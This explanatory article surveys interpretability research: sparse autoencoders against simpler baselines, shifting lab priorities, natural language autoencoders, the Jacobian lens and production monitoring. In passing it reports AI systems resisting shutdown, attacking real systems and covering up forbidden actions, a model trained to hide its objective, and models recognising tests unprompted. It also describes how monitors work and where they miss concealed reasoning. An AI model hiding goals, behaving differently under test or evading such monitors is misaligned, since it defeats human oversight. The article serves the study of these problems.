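|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (Smith and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B, 3,850 prompts of new kinds | About 20 features fitted the training data but generalised worse | Linear probe: about 0.999 |
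| Probing (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B, 113 datasets | Won on 2.2% of datasets, or 8.7% using whole prompts | Best baseline won on nearly all the rest |
| Concept detection (Wu and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 500 concepts | 0.695 by name, 0.917 with labels | Difference in means: 0.942; counting words: 0.914 |
| Steering (Wu and colleagues) | Same models and concepts | 0.165 out of 2 | Prompting: 0.894; difference in means: 0.239 |
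| Steering with better labels (Jørgensen and Hansen) | Gemma 2 9B, Stack Exchange tags | Close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites | Prompting still ahead |
| Hidden objective (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) | One specially trained model, four teams | Among the methods of the three successful teams | Semantic search of the training data also did well |
| Hidden behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Little benefit over chat | Chat: 35.5%; best prompt-level tool: 58.0% |
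| Test recognition (Google DeepMind, Hua) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Showed test-related features growing in training; also used for steering | One pair of prompts gave the best steering direction |
| Dataset flaws (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B, two datasets | Found flaws in both | Logistic regression found them too, with more work |

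## How research attention moved between prompts, features and other methods

The comparisons published in 2025 changed what some interpretability teams worked on. Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research that March, and in December 2026 Anthropic's team announced that its focus had moved away from fully decomposing models. Neither change fits the common account that researchers started with prompts and then moved on to features. Feature-level work certainly grew after 2023, but that doesn't mean prompt-level work declined, as that account also assumes.

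### What the counts can show

Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin says that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. This is the closest thing to a staffing estimate, but it is rough and covers the whole field, including people who work with probes or single neurons and never train an SAE. Without a matching figure for prompt-level work, it can't show how the balance between the two changed.

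One method's share of researchers can grow even while another method gains more people. Suppose the number of feature-level researchers rises from 10 to 300 while the number of prompt-level researchers rises from 1,000 to 5,000. The feature-level share grows from 1% to almost 6%, which someone could fairly call a shift in attention, even though prompt-level work has gained 4,000 people and feature-level work only 290.

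Properly testing whether research attention moved between methods would require yearly counts of papers by method, and no such counts seem to exist. Papers would also be hard to sort, because many studies use both methods. For example, Templeton and colleagues tested their code-error feature by writing new prompts, and Jiang and colleagues used SAE features to study what Grok-4 wrote.

The number of public SAE suites kept growing after Google DeepMind's team lost enthusiasm for SAE research. The team itself released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, and Alibaba released 544 SAEs in 2026. These releases show that companies still considered SAEs worth publishing, but not how many researchers use them.

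Gray Swan collected millions of conversations through its competitions, and OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks. Both are large-scale prompt-level work. We can't directly compare numbers of conversations with numbers of papers or staff, but we see little sign here of a decline in prompt-level work.

Kantamneni and Engels led the comparison of SAE probes with simpler methods on 113 datasets. Engels has since co-written Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme, and Kantamneni is a lead author on Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders. Both moved from SAEs to other methods, a step the common account leaves out, though two careers are weak evidence of a wider shift.

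### Why researchers took up sparse autoencoders

Cammarata says researchers retreated to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed hopelessly tangled. He writes, "If the network really is knotted, there may be no alternative," but he now thinks the network isn't knotted.

Others had more positive reasons for studying SAEs. Google DeepMind's team saw them as "a potential path to an interpretable representation of any activation", which would have made many other problems easier. The team also valued methods that suggest hypotheses nobody would have thought of, which an SAE can do because it needs no labels. Smith and colleagues mention more ambitious uses, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. A model's answers can't settle that question, so researchers were attracted to a method that might reveal what the answers don't show.

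Researchers could also measure progress on SAEs by training a larger dictionary or changing the design, then checking whether reconstruction had improved at the same sparsity. The method continued to work when applied to large commercial models, and public dictionaries let people without much computing power take part in the research. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone type a sentence and see which features it activates.

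Google DeepMind's team now considers its reliance on the measurements a tactical error that slowed it down. A perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody expected one, and the team didn't know what a smaller error would allow it to do. It says that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether SAEs could deliver an interpretable representation.

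Sparse autoencoder features looked less interpretable on Neuronpedia than in the published examples. Smith and colleagues point out that if you type in an arbitrary sentence, the active features don't seem to match clear explanations.

### Google DeepMind steps back

The team tested SAEs on harmful requests because it reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious problems, they should already make something possible that was difficult without them. The task therefore had to be one that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

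Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening, but they say it alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had reported poor results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). Most positive results with proper baselines came from niche settings with simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). No single failure was strong evidence against SAEs, because nobody knew which tasks suited them best. But the team reasoned that if SAEs were a large advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

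In March 2025 the team therefore deprioritised basic SAE research and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. It argued that focusing heavily on SAEs made sense while they might transform the rest of interpretability, but much less so if they were one useful tool among several. The team turned to comparing models before and after training, and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length.

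Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained failures and finding flaws in datasets, and considered them promising for auditing and for forming hypotheses about text. They could imagine returning to SAE research if someone made real progress on the main flaws or found an especially promising direction. For researchers who kept working on SAEs, they suggested studying why SAEs fail on practical tasks and looking for ways to train them with much less compute. Lower-quality SAEs that take less compute to train are a sensible goal if nobody needs the dictionary to be a complete inventory of features.

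### Starting with the simplest method

On 1 December 2025, the team published a wider programme called pragmatic interpretability. Each project starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make very capable AI safe. Researchers then choose a "proxy task" that lets them measure progress towards that goal on today's models. For example, if the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it.

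The programme includes Nanda's advice to try the simplest methods first, which Google DeepMind lists as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought. Prompt-level analysis is therefore a first step in this programme, even for researchers who specialise in model internals. The team thinks that designing a careful intervention on activations takes much the same skill as choosing the best small edit to a prompt. When it studied models that resisted being shut down, it looked for minimal changes to the prompt that would predictably change their behaviour.

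The programme also allows research driven by curiosity. The team recommends setting a time limit on open-ended exploration, then finding a task that would show whether the insight is real. Its own aim is to explore for two weeks. Sometimes the task can be to test a prediction. For example, if a single direction controls refusals, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark full of such statements but fail on a model that deceives more carefully.

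The team doubts, for several reasons, that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a large model completely. SAE reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing. Models can compensate for an intervention, which makes its effects hard to interpret. Agents also take many steps and call outside tools, so a complete explanation would have to cover far more than one pass through the network. The team can't rule out that more time and money would solve these problems. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

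Its assessment of SAEs had changed little since March. It called them "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but said that researchers who already know what they want to study would do better to build a dataset for that purpose.

### Objections to the pragmatic turn

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that this kind of competition is unfair to attempts at understanding, because interpretability methods carry overhead that the simpler methods they are compared with don't. Projects will then survive by beating those baselines, whether or not they explain anything. The post expects that when a field pursues both understanding and practical results, the pursuit of measurable results will crowd out understanding ("the metric one eats the other").

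A baseline such as chain-of-thought monitoring can outperform other methods today because models still write down much of their reasoning. If they stop, a method that did worse in 2025 might become valuable, and by then nobody may be working on it. A good proxy task would have to account for this, perhaps by hiding the chain of thought from every method in the comparison.

A reader commenting on the Google DeepMind post asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. This is a fair objection to choosing projects by their expected benefits. It is a weaker objection to testing the results, since anyone could check the predictions of Newton's mechanics against the planets, and predictions count as a test in the pragmatic programme. We also remember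 Newton because his theory worked, and a fair comparison would include the many people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

Cammarata objects that researchers became pessimistic partly because they misread the evidence from early polysemantic neurons. He thinks they can study a network's own parts directly. If he is right, the disappointing results came from one approach to full understanding and are weaker evidence about the others.

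### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after the change in Google DeepMind's programme, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar one at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail.

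Lindsey says the priorities had shifted over the past year, so much of the change came before the announcement. In October 2025, the team's publication list, the Transformer Circuits Thread, already included a study of whether models can report on their own internal states, alongside small updates on visual features and how to initialise dictionaries.

This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. But Lindsey also argues that safety work needs interpretability more than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then have to establish why the model acted as it did and what in its situation led to the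 decision.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic reached similar research programmes. Google DeepMind stressed that simple methods often work best, while Anthropic stressed that the simplest ones, reading a model's answers and its written reasoning, may stop working.

Anthropic still uses features. In May 2026 its researchers published their method for predicting which features will steer a model, and they use attribution graphs to check results from newer tools. Anthropic says it has learned a great deal from SAEs and attribution graphs. Trained researchers still have to interpret the output, it says, whereas its main alternative to these methods produces ordinary sentences.

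### Turning activations into sentences

Earlier methods for describing activations in words needed examples with known answers. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using a dataset that paired activations with questions and answers. Researchers can build such a dataset only when they already know something about the activations' content, for instance because they wrote the prompt.

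A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this limit by using reconstruction as its test, as an SAE does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a target model and make two more copies of it. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the target and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

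average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstruction. An SAE passes the activation through a short list of feature strengths, while an NLA passes it through a few paragraphs of text.

The verbalizer's prompt contains instructions and a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and let the model write. They cut off the reconstructor after the layer the activation came from. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

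This doesn't work without initial training, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore cut passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise everything before each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this step, the pair explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

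The main training then improves both copies at once. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The three large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, but the models and the scaling of the activations differ too much for a fair ranking of the two methods.

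The formula does not require the text to make sense, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that reconstructs activations perfectly but that people can't understand. The researchers discourage this by first training on readable summaries and penalising the verbalizer for changing too much. The descriptions stay readable, but they also keep the bold headings of the original summaries, so some of their content may be carried over from that first stage of training.

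### Rabbits, Russian and hidden motives

Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model represents "rabbit" before it starts the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same with an NLA in Claude Opus 4.6, and then used the description to change the rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and calculated

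steering direction = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Adding enough of this direction at the end of the first line made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but it is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses. The method also lets a researcher steer the model by editing a sentence, without looking for a feature first.

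Researchers also used NLAs to investigate a practical problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions of one such prompt suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, which could have explained this, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers used the descriptions to form a hypothesis, then tested it with this edit and a search of the training data. The search found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

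Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also reports an audit of the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to hide its objective. The auditor's task is to find the one motive behind the model's dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA found this motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

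This is a clear improvement, and it partly weakens the objection that semantic search could have solved the original audit, since semantic search needs the data. The success rate is still low. If runs were independent, ten runs would produce at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to identify the correct one. Anthropic interprets the result cautiously because the model is artificial.

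### Tests that the model doesn't mention

NLAs also gave Anthropic a way to look for test recognition that never appears in a model's text. In a simulated blackmail scenario, one description included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing of the kind. Across several settings, Anthropic counted how often the descriptions showed signs of such a suspicion:

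| Setting | Descriptions with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations, from users who allowed training on their data | Under 1% |

Nobody knows what the model represented in each case, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. One check was the contrast with real conversations. In another, they rewrote tests to be more realistic, and the signs of suspicion became less common.

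These checks support the measure, but the suspicion could still come from the verbalizer rather than the target model. The verbalizer is a copy of a Claude model and can probably recognise a test itself. If an activation contains enough detail about a contrived scenario, the verbalizer might infer a test even when the target has not. Both explanations predict more suspicion on text that looks more like a test. Editing the suspicion out of a description and steering with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment, could help separate them. If this changed the target's behaviour, the target was probably using the information.

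### Plausible but false descriptions

NLA descriptions sometimes contain plain errors. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually fit the theme of the text but get the details wrong. For example, the description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king from that dynasty whom the passage never mentions.

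This can happen because training rewards a description for leading to the right activation and includes no check that the description is true. If naming a particular king brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, training rewards the verbalizer for naming him.

Auditors most want accounts of the model's reasoning, but an invented account is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the text. The *Trap* post makes the same complaint and adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. SAEs have an advantage here because each feature has a fixed direction and a researcher can calculate exactly what it contributes to the reconstruction.

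Anthropic's researchers handle the problem by reading for themes instead of single claims and by confirming what they find with other methods. They also give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these claims are more likely to be true.

The other drawback of NLAs is that they need much more computation, because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. For a model the size of Qwen3.5-27B, writing 300 tokens takes about 8 trillion multiplications. The encoder of one of its published SAEs needs about 420 million per activation, roughly 19,000 times fewer. In May 2026 Anthropic considered NLAs impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

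### The Jacobian lens

A tool that needs less compute reads activations as single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this tool, the Jacobian lens, to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, whether or not it does. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, we would hope to read "Texas" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

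A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each input number of a calculation would change each output number. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to give one linear map for each layer. Applying the map to an activation produces a list of words. Unlike an SAE, the lens needs no dictionary, but it is limited to concepts that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary.

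Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the name "J-space" for the set of patterns that the lens finds, each of which corresponds to a word. When asked what it is thinking about, Claude tends to name what is in the J-space, and it can change the contents on request. It is less able to report its other internal activity. This suggests that the lens captures a special part of the model's activity, which is useful for finding unwritten reasoning but leaves out much of the automatic processing.

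Some token positions contribute very noisy sensitivities, which weakens the plain average. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and calculates a separate map for each. It then combines the maps using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. The J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Researchers also combine the lens with other methods. Shone and Dunlap used its readings to help choose individual neurons. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

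### Use in production

Most of the tools that companies run at scale to read model internals are simpler than SAEs. When Smith and colleagues stepped back from SAEs, they expected probes to be useful as monitors that need little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal traffic that starts with activation probes. A model then reviews what the agent did, an investigating agent and further automated investigation follow, and people respond to the findings. The reviewing stage is closer to prompt-level analysis, so the system combines internal and prompt-level methods.

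Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. By December 2026, it was also running monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The problems with NLAs help explain this. During an audit, researchers can spend days checking a suspicious description against the training data or with a steering experiment. A monitor has to judge far more text and decide immediately. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 100,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations. Missed cases are a greater danger and harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of what a model concealed.

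Older forms of monitoring also have weaknesses. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's announcement, describes monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. It warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.
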